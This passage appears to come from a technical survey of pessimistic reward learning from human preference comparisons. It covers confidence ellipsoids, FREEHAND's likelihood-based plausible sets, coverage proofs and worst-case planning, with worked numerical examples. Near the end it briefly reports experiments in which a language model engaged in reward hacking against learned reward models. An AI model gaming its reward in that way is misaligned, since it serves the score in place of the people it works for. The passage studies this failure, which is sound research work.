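Before applying the formula, Zhu and colleagues subtract a reference vector from the features to remove uncertainty that doesn't affect which answer is better. For example, suppose two answers have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them tests only the second weight, so the first stays completely uncertain and both answers have very low worst-case rewards. But the first weight adds the same amount to both rewards. Subtracting (1, 0) from both feature vectors removes it from the calculation.

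### Four options and one unlucky label

Zhu and colleagues use an example with four options to show that acting on the MLE can fail no matter how many comparisons there are. The true weights are −1, 0.1 and 0.9. The third feature is always zero, and its weight is included only to make the weights sum to zero, as required.

| Option | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1 with option 2 |
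| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | n − 1 with option 1, one with option 3 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | one with option 2 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | none |

Option 4 is the best option and appears in no comparisons, but its reward can still be estimated accurately. Options 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature, so the n − 1 comparisons between them measure the second weight, which equals option 4's reward. The estimate of the first weight depends on the single comparison between options 2 and 3.

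Option 2 wins that comparison with probability σ(−1) = 0.27. If it does, and the other comparisons split in a typical way, the best fit makes the first weight positive. The fitted reward then ranks option 1 above option 4 and option 2 above option 3. A policy that maximises this reward picks option 1 or 2 and loses at least 1.0 compared with option 4. As n grows, the expected loss approaches 0.27 instead of zero. The theorem gives a weaker lower bound of 0.1 for every n above 1, though the proof assumes more than 500 comparisons.

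A pessimist avoids the mistake. The ellipsoid is narrow along the second weight and very wide along the first, so options 1 and 2 have poor worst-case rewards. Option 3 has a worst-case reward of zero because all its features are zero. Option 4's worst-case reward is its estimated reward minus a margin that shrinks like 1/√n. The pessimist therefore chooses option 3 while the margin is large, at a loss of only 0.1, and switches to option 4 once the margin is small enough. The likelihood region with ζ = 1.92 leads to the same choices. With this region, if the comparisons of options 1 and 2 come out in their expected proportion, the margin is about 3.9/√n and the switch happens at about 1,500 comparisons.

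In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, each repeated 100 times, Zhu and colleagues found that the MLE converged to the true weights but the policy based on it stayed bad, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrank. The MLE could converge without yielding a good policy because they measured convergence with Σ, in which an error in the first weight counts with a factor of only 1/n.

The example is artificial in that the number of comparisons between options 2 and 3 stays at one while the dataset grows, and collecting more of them would fix the problem. But it still shows that good data about the best option is not enough to make the MLE safe. The three-option example that the same researchers later gave in *Iterative Data Smoothing* went wrong only when a reward estimate was infinite, whereas here every weight is bounded.

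### How the ellipsoid differs from the likelihood region

Near its maximum, the log-likelihood is approximately a quadratic function. If the MLE lies inside the allowed range, the slope there is zero and

L(θ) ≈ L(θ̂) − ½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂), where H = Σ_i σ′(θ̂·x_i) x_i x_iᵀ.

The sum runs over the comparisons, and σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) is the slope of the logistic curve. Requiring L(θ) ≥ L(θ̂) − ζ then amounts to

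(θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂) ≤ 2ζ,

which is an ellipsoid. If every comparison has the same slope w, then H is nw times the matrix Σ of Zhu and colleagues. With λ = 0, their set and the approximate likelihood region have the same shape, and they coincide when the squared radius is 2ζ/(nw).

In the example with seven preferences out of ten, H is 10 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 2.1. At ζ = 1.92, the quadratic approximation gives reward differences from −0.51 to 2.20, while the likelihood region runs from −0.43 to 2.38. Because the approximation is symmetric, it includes differences at its lower end whose log-likelihood is up to 2.15 below the maximum, but it stops at its upper end where the log-likelihood is only 1.54 below the maximum. With 70 preferences out of 100, the two intervals are nearly the same, with the approximation running from 0.42 to 1.27 and the likelihood region from 0.43 to 1.29.

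The slopes are rarely all equal, and this is the more important difference. Suppose people compare one pair 100 times and split 50–50, and compare an unrelated pair 100 times and split 95–5. The matrix Σ gives the two reward differences equal weight because it only counts comparisons. In H the first pair has a weight of 25 and the second 4.75, so the approximate likelihood region is 2.3 times as wide for the second pair. The wider range is appropriate because changing a large reward difference barely changes the choice probabilities.

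Zhu and colleagues make up for the missing slopes by using the smallest possible slope, γ, everywhere. In the four-option example, γ is about 0.0035, while the slope at indifference is 0.25. The radius is therefore about 72 times what it would be if every slope were 0.25, even for pairs on which people are evenly split.

The quadratic form also fails when the data are unanimous. If A wins all ten comparisons and the reward difference is capped at 3, the MLE is 3, where the log-likelihood is still rising. An ellipsoid that uses only the curvature at 3 extends down to 0.08. The likelihood region extends down only to 1.30 because it also accounts for the slope.

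### FREEHAND

Reward models for language are neural networks, whose rewards are not linear in the weights. Zhu and colleagues extended their error bound to this case, but the bound gained a term that does not shrink as n grows, and they left open how to remove it. Zhan and colleagues avoided the difficulty in May 2023 by working with the log-likelihood itself. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, fits the MLE, forms the plausible set with tolerance ζ as defined at the start, and plans against the least favourable reward function in the set.

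The reward class can contain linear functions or neural networks, and each function can score a whole trajectory at once. Any other known increasing curve can replace the logistic curve. If the learner does not know how its environment responds to actions, a second version of FREEHAND also builds a confidence set of the same form over models of the environment. OMLE uses the same set, but FREEHAND uses it pessimistically on fixed data. With linear rewards, the guarantee matches that of Zhu and colleagues up to logarithmic factors.

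The guarantee assumes realizability, bounded rewards, and pairs drawn independently from fixed distributions. Coverage holds under weaker assumptions, and the proof is short when the reward class is finite.

### Coverage for a finite class

Let the class R contain |R| reward functions, including the true one, r*. Take some other member r and consider one comparison. Suppose A wins with probability p* under r* and with probability p under r. The likelihood ratio of r to r* is p/p* if A wins and (1 − p)/(1 − p*) if B wins. Its mean over the labels that r* generates is

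p* × p/p* + (1 − p*) × (1 − p)/(1 − p*) = p + (1 − p) = 1.

For example, if p* is 0.7 and p is 0.5, the ratio is 0.71 with probability 0.7 and 1.67 with probability 0.3, so its mean is 1. Because the labels are independent, the ratio for all n comparisons is a product of n independent factors, each with mean 1, so its mean is also 1.

By Markov's inequality, which also gave Royall's benchmark of 8 its modest guarantee, a non-negative quantity with mean 1 reaches |R|/δ with probability at most δ/|R|. The class contains fewer than |R| wrong reward functions. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of their likelihood ratios reaches this level is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, which is less than δ.

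So with probability at least 1 − δ, no member of the class has a log-likelihood more than ln(|R|/δ) above that of r*. The MLE is a member of the class, whichever one it turns out to be. Hence L(r̂) − L(r*) ≤ ln(|R|/δ), and r* belongs to the plausible set with

ζ = ln(|R|/δ).

The union bound accounts for the researcher picking the best fit after seeing the labels, which the fixed likelihood ratio could not do. For 1,000 reward functions and 95% coverage, the tolerance is ln(20,000) ≈ 9.9. It rises to 16.8 for a million functions at the same coverage, and to 11.5 for 1,000 functions at 99% coverage. The tolerance does not depend on the number of comparisons.

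The tolerance sometimes has to grow with the size of the class. In the earlier example of ten separate pairs, the true reward function's log-likelihood is always 6.93 below that of the best fit, so any smaller tolerance has zero coverage. The same is true of a finite class that contains the true reward function and 1,024 others, one for each possible set of ten labels, if each of the others makes its own set of labels practically certain. The formula then gives a tolerance of 9.93, about ln 20 more than needed. With a hundred such pairs, the true reward function is 69.3 below the best fit. The formula's tolerance of 72.3 is large enough to include it, but Wilks's 62.2 is too small.

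In other classes, the union bound gives a larger tolerance than necessary. If the 1,000 functions are closely spaced values of a single reward difference, a tolerance near 1.92 is enough in large samples, because neighbouring values fit the data about equally well. The union bound adds up each function's chance of fitting better than the true one, as if no two could do so on the same data.

Two conditions are easy to violate in practice. First, the researcher must fix the class before seeing the labels. Someone who tries five architectures and keeps the one that fits best should count the members of all five. Second, the likelihood must be the real probability of the labels. For example, InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI released in 2022, learned from rankings of several answers, which its developers split into pairs and treated as separate comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove that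 the estimate from such pairs still converges, though with more variance than one based on the likelihood of the whole ranking.

However, the justification for the tolerance no longer holds. Suppose a person is indifferent among three answers, so each of the six rankings has probability 1/6. Under the true reward, the split likelihood of any ranking is (1/2)³ = 1/8. If another reward makes one ranking practically certain, its likelihood ratio to the true reward is about 8 when that ranking occurs and about 0 otherwise, so the mean ratio is about 8/6 ≈ 1.33 instead of 1. After a hundred rankings the mean could be about 3 × 10¹², and Markov's inequality gives no useful bound.

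### Bracketing numbers

A linear or neural reward class is infinite, so ln(|R|/δ) is infinite too. But many rewards in the class predict almost the same choices. These can be grouped in the proof, provided that each group has one function that bounds all its predictions from above.

Zhan and colleagues do this with brackets. An ε-bracket consists of a lower and an upper function, each of which assigns a number to each label of every possible comparison. The lower function never exceeds the upper one, and for every comparison the gaps for the two labels sum to at most ε. A reward function belongs to the bracket if its predicted probabilities always lie between the two functions. The bracketing number N(ε) is the smallest number of ε-brackets that together contain every reward function in the class.

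With a single pair of options, a reward function predicts one number, the probability p that A wins. A bracket can contain all values of p in an interval of width ε/2. The gap is then ε/2 for the label "A wins" and ε/2 for "B wins", so about 2/ε brackets cover every p from 0 to 1. With 100 comparisons and ε = 1/100, that is about 200 brackets.

The coverage proof then goes through with upper functions in place of reward functions. An upper function is not quite a probability, since its values for the two labels can add up to as much as 1 + ε. With ε = 1/n, the mean of its likelihood ratio to r* over all n comparisons is at most (1 + 1/n)ⁿ, which is less than e ≈ 2.72. Markov's inequality and a union bound over the N(1/n) upper functions limit all their ratios at once. Every reward function assigns the observed labels no more probability than its upper function does, so the limit applies to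 the MLE as well. In the theorem, the tolerance is

ζ = c · ln(N(1/n)/δ).

Zhan and colleagues say only that c is a universal constant, meaning that it does not depend on the class, the data or δ. That is enough to show how the required number of comparisons grows, but computing the set requires a value for c.

The choice of c can change what the set implies. For one pair and 100 comparisons at 95%, ln(N/δ) is ln(4,000) ≈ 8.29. If A wins 70 of the 100, a reward function that scores A and B equally has a log-likelihood 8.23 below the maximum. The set would just include that function with c = 1, and with c = 2 it would also include reward functions under which people prefer B 59% of the time. Later work gave explicit constants.

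For linear rewards with d features, Zhan and colleagues prove that ln N(ε) is at most of order d ln(BL/ε), where B and L again bound the weights and features. Nearby weight vectors give nearly the same rewards and therefore nearly the same choice probabilities, so it suffices to cover a d-dimensional ball of radius B with small balls. The number of small balls needed grows like the d-th power of BL/ε.

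The tolerance grows in proportion to the number of features, as Wilks's roughly does, but with an additional factor of about ln n. For a class with 1,000 features, a BL of 10 and 10,000 comparisons, the tolerance would be about 11,500 if the unstated constants were all 1. The set would then be too large to rank any two options, as with Wilks's tolerance for a large network.

### Members predict choices almost as the truth does

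Even the set of all reward functions has full coverage, so Zhan and colleagues must also show that every member of the plausible set is close to the truth. They take this result from the 2022 paper by Liu and colleagues on partly observed environments and from a related paper of their own. For a finite class, we can prove it by applying the tools of the coverage proof to the square root of the likelihood ratio.

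The mean of the ratio stays at 1 however different the two reward functions are, but the mean of its square root is below 1 whenever their predictions differ. With p* = 0.7 and p = 0.5, that mean is √0.35 + √0.15 ≈ 0.979 per comparison. After 1,000 such comparisons it is 0.979^1,000, less than one in a billion, so the rival almost certainly fits much worse than the true reward function.

In general, let 1 − h be the mean square root for one comparison, averaged over the pairs people might be asked about. After n comparisons the mean is (1 − h)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nh). Markov's inequality and the union bound then give, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every r in the class,

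nh ≤ ½ [L(r*) − L(r)] + ln(|R|/δ).

A member of the plausible set has a log-likelihood at most ζ below the maximum, and therefore at most ζ below that of r*. The squared difference between two choice probabilities is at most twice the corresponding h. So for every member of the set,

average of (p − p*)² ≤ [ζ + 2 ln(|R|/δ)] / n.

With 1,000 reward functions, δ = 0.05 and ζ = 9.9, the right-hand side is 29.7/n. After 10,000 comparisons, the root-mean-square error is therefore at most 5.5 percentage points for every member of the set. Lowering the tolerance would tighten this bound but weaken the case that the set contains the true reward function.

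The average is over pairs drawn the same way as the data, so the bound does not limit errors on kinds of pairs that the data rarely or never include.

### The curvature factor

A policy's value depends on rewards, so the last step turns close choice probabilities into close reward differences. If Δ and Δ* are the differences that r and r* assign to a pair, the mean value theorem gives

|p − p*| = σ′(z) × |Δ − Δ*| for some z between Δ and Δ*.

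Where the logistic curve is flat, a small error in probability can hide a large error in reward. The curvature factor κ is one over the smallest slope that can occur. If all rewards lie between 0 and r_max, differences lie between −r_max and r_max, and the slope is smallest at the ends:

κ = 1/σ′(r_max) = 2 + e^(r_max) + e^(−r_max).

The error in reward differences is therefore at most κ times the error in probabilities. The table continues the example with 1,000 reward functions. Its third column shows the bound on the typical error in reward differences after 10,000 comparisons, and its last column shows the number of comparisons needed to lower that bound to 0.5.

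| Largest reward | κ | Error bound, 10,000 comparisons | Comparisons for a bound of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 0.28 | about 3,100 |
| 3 | 22 | 1.2 | about 58,000 |
| 5 | about 150 | 8.2 | about 2.7 million |
| 10 | about 22,000 | about 1,200 | about 58 billion |

For rewards up to 10, a bound of 1,200 is useless, since two reward differences can never be more than 20 apart. The bound is this loose partly because large reward differences are hard to tell apart. People choose the worse option about 7 times in 1,000 when the difference is 5 and about once in 22,000 when it is 10, so distinguishing the two takes a very large number of comparisons. But the bound is also loose because κ applies the flattest slope to every pair. If most pairs in the data have differences below 2, their slopes are at least 0.105, and the realistic conversion factor is below 10.

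The curvature factor κ does not affect coverage. FREEHAND's tolerance does not contain it, and the true reward is as likely to be in the set when rewards reach 10 as when they reach 1. The radius of Zhu and colleagues' ellipsoid does include this factor, written as 1/γ, so their set expands as rewards get larger. Not expanding this way seems to be an advantage of the likelihood region, which is wide only where the observed choices leave the rewards uncertain.

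κ can become very large for long trajectories, because the total reward can grow with the number of steps and κ grows exponentially with the total. Zhan and colleagues propose asking people to compare single actions instead. They assume that people judge an action by how well things would go if the best policy were followed afterwards. The resulting differences between actions can be much smaller than total rewards, which makes the exponent in κ smaller.

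Mistakes in people's choices can help identify the best policy. Wang and colleagues prove that if people always choose the option with the higher reward, however small the gap, the best policy can be impossible to identify, because the labels show the order of the options but not the distances between them. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. One policy always produces B, and another produces A or C with equal probability. The second policy is better if the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between B and C, and worse if it is smaller, but error-free comparisons of the three options cannot determine which gap is larger.

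## Planning against the worst plausible reward, and what the tolerance does to the plan

Once FREEHAND has built the plausible set, it still has to settle on one policy, and the reward functions in the set may disagree about which policy is best. Zhan and colleagues use the cautious rule that economists and statisticians had studied earlier. They score each policy by the plausible reward function least favourable to it and choose the policy with the highest score. Write J(π; r) for the average reward of policy π under r, and μ for a known reference policy. FREEHAND returns the policy π that maximises

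min over r in the plausible set of [ J(π; r) − J(μ; r) ].

The expression in brackets is π's lead over the reference policy under r. The minimum is inside the maximum, so the least favourable reward function can differ between policies. Solving this problem exactly is computationally hard in general, and practical versions replace the limit on the log-likelihood with a penalty.

### Three responses

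Suppose a language model can give response A, B or C to a prompt. A beat B in 70 of 100 comparisons, C beat B in 3 of 4, and nobody compared A with C. The reference policy always gives B. The maximum-likelihood reward puts A ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85 above B and C ln 3 ≈ 1.10 above B, so a policy optimised against it gives C.

The log-likelihood is the sum of two terms, one that depends only on A's lead over B and one that depends only on C's. The least favourable reward function for A therefore keeps C's lead at its best fit and lowers A's lead until the log-likelihood is ζ below its maximum. The same holds for C with the roles reversed. The table gives the resulting worst-case leads when the rewards are unbounded, and B's lead over itself is always zero.

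| Tolerance ζ | Worst-case lead of A | Worst-case lead of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 1.10 | C |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.02 | A |
| 1.92 | 0.43 | −0.96 | A |
| 5 | 0.18 | −2.29 | A |
| 10 | −0.08 | −4.06 | B |

The planner switches from C to A at ζ ≈ 0.038, where both plans have a worst-case lead of 0.79. This switch happens at a small ζ because four comparisons barely constrain C's reward. The planner switches from A to B at ζ ≈ 8.23, which is the shortfall of a reward function that scores A and B equally.

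These thresholds assume that the planner must pick one response, but FREEHAND also allows random policies, which shift them slightly. The planner then always gives C up to ζ ≈ 0.025, mixes A and C up to ζ ≈ 8.75, and always gives B beyond that. At ζ = 1.92, the best mixture gives A 94% of the time and C 6%, and its worst-case lead is 0.45, compared with 0.43 for A alone. Mixing helps because a reward function that is bad for both A and C has to fit both sets of comparisons badly, and the two shortfalls in fit together cannot exceed ζ.

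The plan depends on the choice of tolerance. Wilks's value for two unknown differences is 3.00, which leads to A or a mixture that is mostly A. The formula in Zhan and colleagues' theorem gives a much larger tolerance. With 104 comparisons, about 208 brackets cover the possible choice probabilities for each pair, so about 43,000 cover both pairs together. At 95%, and with the unstated constant set to 1, the tolerance is ln(43,264/0.05) ≈ 13.7. With that tolerance, the planner returns B, although people preferred A to B by 70 to 30. Doubling all the counts would restore A, because the tolerance would rise only to 15.1, below the 16.5 then needed to move the plan away from A.

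### Subtracting the reference policy's value

Comparisons cannot distinguish r from r plus a constant. If rewards were unbounded and we left out the term J(μ; r), every policy would have a worst-case value of minus infinity, because the constant could be as negative as we like.

Bounding the rewards does not fully solve this. Suppose they must lie between 0 and 3, and ζ is 10. The reward function that gives all three responses 0 has a shortfall of 8.75, so it belongs to the plausible set. Every policy then has a worst-case value of 0, and the planner cannot choose between them. With the subtraction, the worst-case leads are −0.08 for A, 0 for B and −2.73 for C, so the planner chooses B.

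*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that J(μ; r) does not depend on π, so subtracting it does not change the ranking of policies under any single reward function r. The term matters only because taking the minimum compares different reward functions. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adopts FREEHAND's confidence set and worst-case step, and keeps the reference term for this reason. The reference vector that Zhu and colleagues subtract from the features serves the same purpose.

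However, the outcome can depend on the choice of reference policy. If the reference policy gave C instead of B, the planner would give C at every tolerance. The best-fitting reward function is always in the plausible set and ranks C first, so no other policy has a positive worst-case lead over C. In general, staying with the reference policy is optimal for the planner whenever some plausible reward function ranks that policy first.

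Zhan and colleagues recommend setting μ to the distribution that produced one of the two options in each recorded pair. If that distribution is unknown, the average reward of those options in the dataset can replace J(μ; r), which adds an error of order √(ln(1/δ)/n).

Their recommendation is based on a guarantee that the planner's policy will do no worse than the reference policy. The reference policy's lead over itself is zero under every reward function, so if the planner is free to choose it, the policy it returns must have a worst-case lead of at least zero. If the true reward function is in the plausible set, the returned policy's true lead is at least as large as its worst-case lead, and so is also at least zero. This argument does not require the comparisons to be informative about any particular policy, so it holds in the example with three responses even though C has only four comparisons.

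### Theorem 1 and the concentrability coefficient

Doing no worse than the reference is a weak promise if the reference is poor. Theorem 1 of Zhan and colleagues compares the returned policy π̂ with any target policy, such as the best one. Under realizability and bounded rewards, and with the tolerance ζ = c · ln(N(1/n)/δ), it states that with probability at least 1 − δ

J(target; r*) − J(π̂; r*) ≤ constant × M × κ × √( ln(N(1/n)/δ) / n ).

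Here κ is the curvature factor and M is the concentrability coefficient, which measures how poorly the recorded comparisons inform us about the target policy. Each reward function r in the class has a ratio. Its numerator is the average amount by which r underestimates the target's lead over the reference. Its denominator is the root-mean-square error of r's reward differences on pairs drawn the same way as the data. M is the largest of these ratios, or zero if none is positive.

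In the example with three responses, suppose each response's reward is a free parameter and future pairs arrive in the same proportions as the data. An error in C's lead affects only 4 comparisons in 104, so M is √(104/4) ≈ 5.1 when the target is C. It is √(104/100) ≈ 1.02 when the target is A, and zero when the target is B, the reference itself. The number of comparisons the theorem requires for a given accuracy grows with M², so competing with C requires 25 times as many as competing with A.

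With the reference distribution that Zhan and colleagues recommend, M is at most the square root of the per-trajectory ratio, which is the largest factor by which the target policy produces some trajectory more often than the data do. M can be far smaller when the reward class links different options. In Zhu and colleagues' example with four options, the ratio is infinite because the best option appears in no comparison. But with option 3 as the reference, M is only about 1 because comparisons of the other options reveal the best one's reward.

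If the true reward function is in the set, π̂'s true lead is at least its worst-case lead, which is at least the target's worst-case lead because the planner chose π̂ over the target. So π̂'s loss relative to the target is at most the target's true lead minus the target's worst-case lead. This difference is the amount by which one plausible reward function underestimates the target's lead, and by the definition of M, it is at most M times that function's error on recorded pairs.

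The argument doesn't require a bound on the error for π̂, so the guarantee can hold even when the data inform us about one good policy and little else. If we planned using only the MLE reward, we would also need to rule out large overestimates of the chosen policy's value.

### When people compare whole trajectories

The per-trajectory ratio can be very large in tasks with many steps. Suppose that at each of 20 steps the target policy always takes an action that appears in the data half the time, independently of the other steps. The ratio is then 2 at each step and 2²⁰, about a million, for the whole trajectory. Zhan and colleagues prove that support at each step is not enough in general, even when the true reward is a sum of rewards for single steps.

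The proof uses a task that reduces to two steps and two actions, x and y. In one version, half the recorded trajectories take x and then y, and the other half take y and then x. One candidate reward function gives 1 for each x and 0 for each y, and the other does the reverse. Every recorded trajectory has a total reward of 1 under both, so people choose at random in every comparison, and no number of comparisons can tell the two functions apart. Under each function, the best policy takes the rewarded action twice and earns 2. Any policy's values under the two functions add up to 2, so it falls at least 1 short of the best policy under one of them. Yet each action appears half the time at each step, so the per-step ratio is only 2.

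FREEHAND keeps both reward functions in this case. No plan beats the recorded behaviour under both, so the best worst-case improvement is zero, and FREEHAND can guarantee only that its plan does no worse than the data.

A further lower bound shows that dependence on the per-trajectory ratio is unavoidable in the worst case. If this ratio is R, no method can guarantee a loss much below √((R − 1)/n) once n is large. This bound nearly matches Theorem 1 in its dependence on R and n.

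Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, found an exception. They assume that rewards add up over steps and that the data came from a single Markov policy, meaning one whose choice of action depends only on the current state. Support at each step is then enough, though the guarantee weakens by a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. The two-step task violates the second assumption, because its trajectories contain y at the second step exactly when they contain x at the first. A Markov policy that chose each action half the time would also produce trajectories with x at both steps and trajectories with y at both steps, each a quarter of the time, and comparisons with those trajectories would reveal the true reward.

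The general argument is similar. A reward function could overestimate the first part of a trajectory and underestimate the rest by the same amount. But under a Markov policy, what happens after a given state does not depend on how the trajectory reached it. If the errors before or after a frequently visited state varied much, they could not cancel on every trajectory, so the comparisons would reveal them.

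The exception helps little for language models that generate text token by token. The state is usually all the text so far, so the last state contains nearly the whole response. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the per-step ratio is then essentially the per-trajectory ratio.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a related guarantee for a pessimistic method that needs step-by-step support only for the target policy. With H steps and a per-step ratio of R, the error is of order H²√(R/n), apart from constants that depend on the choice model. This guarantee relies on rewards adding up across steps. They show that if a trajectory instead counts as a success only when every step succeeds, a learner that sees only whole-trajectory outcomes may need on the order of 2^H trajectories, even with a per-step ratio of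 at most 2.

### Too little tolerance and too much

The role of ζ is easiest to see for a finite class of |R| reward functions. Combining the proof above with the earlier bound on errors in choice probabilities gives, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

J(target; r*) − J(π̂; r*) ≤ M κ √( [ζ + 2 ln(|R|/δ)] / n ), provided ζ ≥ ln(|R|/δ).

The condition on ζ ensures coverage. If ζ is smaller than the condition requires, the set may exclude the true reward function, and π̂'s true lead may then be smaller than its worst-case lead. Suppose B is better than C by 1. C would still win at least three of four comparisons in about 6% of data sets. If it wins exactly three, the true reward function has a shortfall of at least 2.00, so any smaller ζ excludes it. At ζ = 0 the planner chooses C, which is worse than the reference by 1, violating the guarantee of doing no worse.

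At ζ = 0.5 the set still excludes the true reward, but the planner chooses A. Coverage is sufficient for the guarantee, but the planner can choose well without it, so a tolerance that is too small in theory may still work well on a particular problem.

Raising ζ above the required level weakens the bound. In the earlier example with 1,000 reward functions and 10,000 comparisons, the required tolerance of 9.9 makes the square root in the bound 0.055. A tolerance of 99 roughly doubles it to 0.109, and a tolerance of 990 raises it to 0.318. Once ζ is much larger than the logarithmic term, the bound grows roughly as √(ζ/n), so quadrupling the tolerance roughly doubles the bound.

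The bound is often very loose, though. If rewards lie between 0 and 3, κ is 22. At the required tolerance, the bound is then about 1.2 when M is 1 and about 6 when M is 5.1. The second figure is useless because no policy can lose more than 3. The bound is more useful for showing how the guarantee changes with ζ and n than for predicting the loss on a given problem.

How much reward a large tolerance loses in the example depends on the true rewards. If they equal the best-fitting ones, C is the best response, so giving A loses 0.25 and giving B loses 1.10. If B is instead better than C by 1, a planner that gives A loses nothing by avoiding C, and excess caution does harm only above ζ ≈ 8.23, where the planner avoids A as well.

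### A tolerance on the total or on the average

All these results apply ζ to the total log-likelihood. Training code for reward models usually reports the average per comparison, and it is easy to set the tolerance on that scale instead. For a dataset of n comparisons, an average tolerance of α is a total tolerance of αn, so keeping α fixed makes the total tolerance grow in proportion to n.

Suppose people keep comparing the three responses and the proportions stay at 70% and 75%. Every shortfall, and so every threshold, grows in proportion to the number of comparisons. With the total tolerance fixed at 1.92, the planner gives A at first. It switches to C once there are about 50 times as many comparisons, because the lower threshold then passes 1.92. By that point it has about 200 comparisons for C.

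With 104 comparisons, a total tolerance of 1.92 is an average tolerance of 0.0185. If this average is held fixed as comparisons are added, the plausible set never shrinks. The worst-case leads remain 0.43 for A and −0.96 for C even after a million comparisons, so the planner never switches. It keeps losing 0.25 per response to guard against a possibility that the data have long since ruled out. In the error bound, ζ/n stays at α, so the bound approaches Mκ√α instead of zero.

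For an infinite class, the total tolerance in Theorem 1 grows only logarithmically with n, so the average tolerance per comparison still goes to zero. An average tolerance of 0.001 tuned on 10,000 comparisons gives a total of 10. Keeping that average for a million comparisons raises the total to 1,000, far more than the theorem's growth would justify. A fixed average tolerance makes more sense as protection against a wrong choice model than against having too few comparisons.

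### Whether worst-case planning is too cautious

The usual argument for pessimism is that a learner with fixed data cannot test a high estimate, and the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes it too. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) adds a statistical reason. The same data determine both the errors in the fitted reward and the policy that exploits them, so error bounds for a policy fixed in advance don't apply. Using a lower bound on each policy's value avoids this problem.

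Worst-case planning can also prevent a large error with little loss in performance. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) compares rules for choosing a policy from a confidence set. In one of its examples, maximising worst-case performance gives up a negligible amount in one possible world to avoid an error of 1 in another. The more common rule in offline reinforcement learning, which bases its pessimism on value estimates, can be suboptimal.

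A pessimistic planner avoids options because the data provide little information about them, even though their true value may be high. Response C may be the best of the three, but with the dataset fixed, there will be no new evidence to show this.

*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) describes a more complete failure. Its rule scores each response by the lowest reward that any plausible reward function assigns to it. In the paper's example, each of the two responses is unacceptable under some plausible reward function, so both score 0 and the rule cannot return a good one.

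This objection is weaker against FREEHAND, which takes one minimum for the whole policy. Suppose every plausible reward function gives 1 to exactly one of the two responses and 0 to the other. A policy that picks between them with equal probability has a value of one half under all of these functions, so its worst-case value is one half. The response-by-response rule gives it zero, because it combines the worst score of each response, which is 0, even though no plausible reward function gives 0 to both.

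The same thing happens with A and C. At ζ = 1.92, the mixture of 94% A and 6% C has a worst-case lead of 0.45, compared with 0.35 from adding up the separate worst cases. A reward function that was worst for both responses at once would have a shortfall of 3.84, twice the tolerance, so it isn't in the set.

Xiong and colleagues prove a similar result for linear rewards and an objective that also includes a KL penalty. One version of their method subtracts a single penalty based on the uncertainty of the policy's average features. This version has the tighter uncertainty term, since errors in different responses can partly cancel in the average. It also keeps the guarantee of doing no worse than the reference, whatever the data. The other version subtracts a separate penalty from each response's reward. It is easier to use because it produces an ordinary reward function that standard training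 methods can optimise.

The advantage of a shared tolerance is less clear once we choose ζ for coverage, because a set that covers many rewards at once needs a larger tolerance. Suppose that on each of 100 prompts, a new response beat the reference response in 70 of 100 comparisons. For 95% coverage, Wilks's tolerance for all 100 reward differences together is 62.2. Separate intervals that are jointly valid at about the same level need a tolerance of about 6.1 each. For a policy that gives the new response to every prompt, the shared set lowers the estimated average lead of 0.85 by 0.24, and the separate intervals lower it by 0.73. For a policy that changes its answer to only one prompt, the shared set lowers the estimated lead on that prompt by about 2.3, which puts it below zero, so we would reject the change. The separate interval still lowers the lead by only 0.73, so it stays positive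 and we would accept the change.

Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets*, make this comparison for linear rewards that the learner observes directly, with noise. They prove that, up to logarithmic factors, the error bound for a box-shaped confidence set is at least as good as the bound for the usual ellipsoid. When each option has its own reward, the box amounts to a separate interval for each option's reward. Their result ignores factors like the shared set's threefold advantage in the first case. In the second case, the shared set's disadvantage grows with the square root of the number of prompts, apart from such factors.

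Caution at this stage can also affect later training, which none of these theorems cover because they all concern a single decision from fixed data. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports experiments in which a language model was trained first on fixed preference data and then against an ensemble of learned reward models. A larger KL penalty for leaving the reference policy in the first stage led to more damage from reward hacking in the second. The paper's explanation is that the penalty made the model's responses less varied. The experiments didn't vary ζ, so they don't show that a large tolerance would have the same effect.

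## From an unknown constant to a tolerance that can be computed, 2023 to 2026

FREEHAND's plausible set cannot be computed from its theorem alone, because the tolerance contains a constant that Zhan and colleagues leave unspecified. The theorem also covers only a dataset of fixed size, whereas many learners keep collecting comparisons and check the results as they arrive. A fixed tolerance fails under repeated checking. For example, if the set is rebuilt at ζ = 1.92 after every new comparison of the same pair, it will eventually exclude the true reward, even though each set on its own has about 95% coverage. Work published from 2023 onwards addresses both problems by reviving an older method from sequential statistics.

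### Predicting each label in advance

Kirschner, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing*, trace the method to an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939, to Wald's sequential tests of the 1940s, and to the confidence sets that Robbins and his collaborators developed around 1970. It needs a predictor, which is any rule that states a probability for the next label using only the earlier ones. Write q_i for the probability the predictor gave to the i-th label, and p*_i for the probability under the true reward r*. The sequential likelihood ratio after n comparisons is

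R_n = (q_1 / p*_1) × (q_2 / p*_2) × … × (q_n / p*_n).

Each new factor has a mean of 1 under the true reward, by the same calculation as in the coverage proof for a finite class. That proof fixed the rival reward in advance. Here the mean is 1 for any pair and any prediction, so the predictor can revise its probabilities after every label, and the learner can choose the next pair based on earlier labels. R_n is therefore a martingale, a process whose expected next value always equals its current value.

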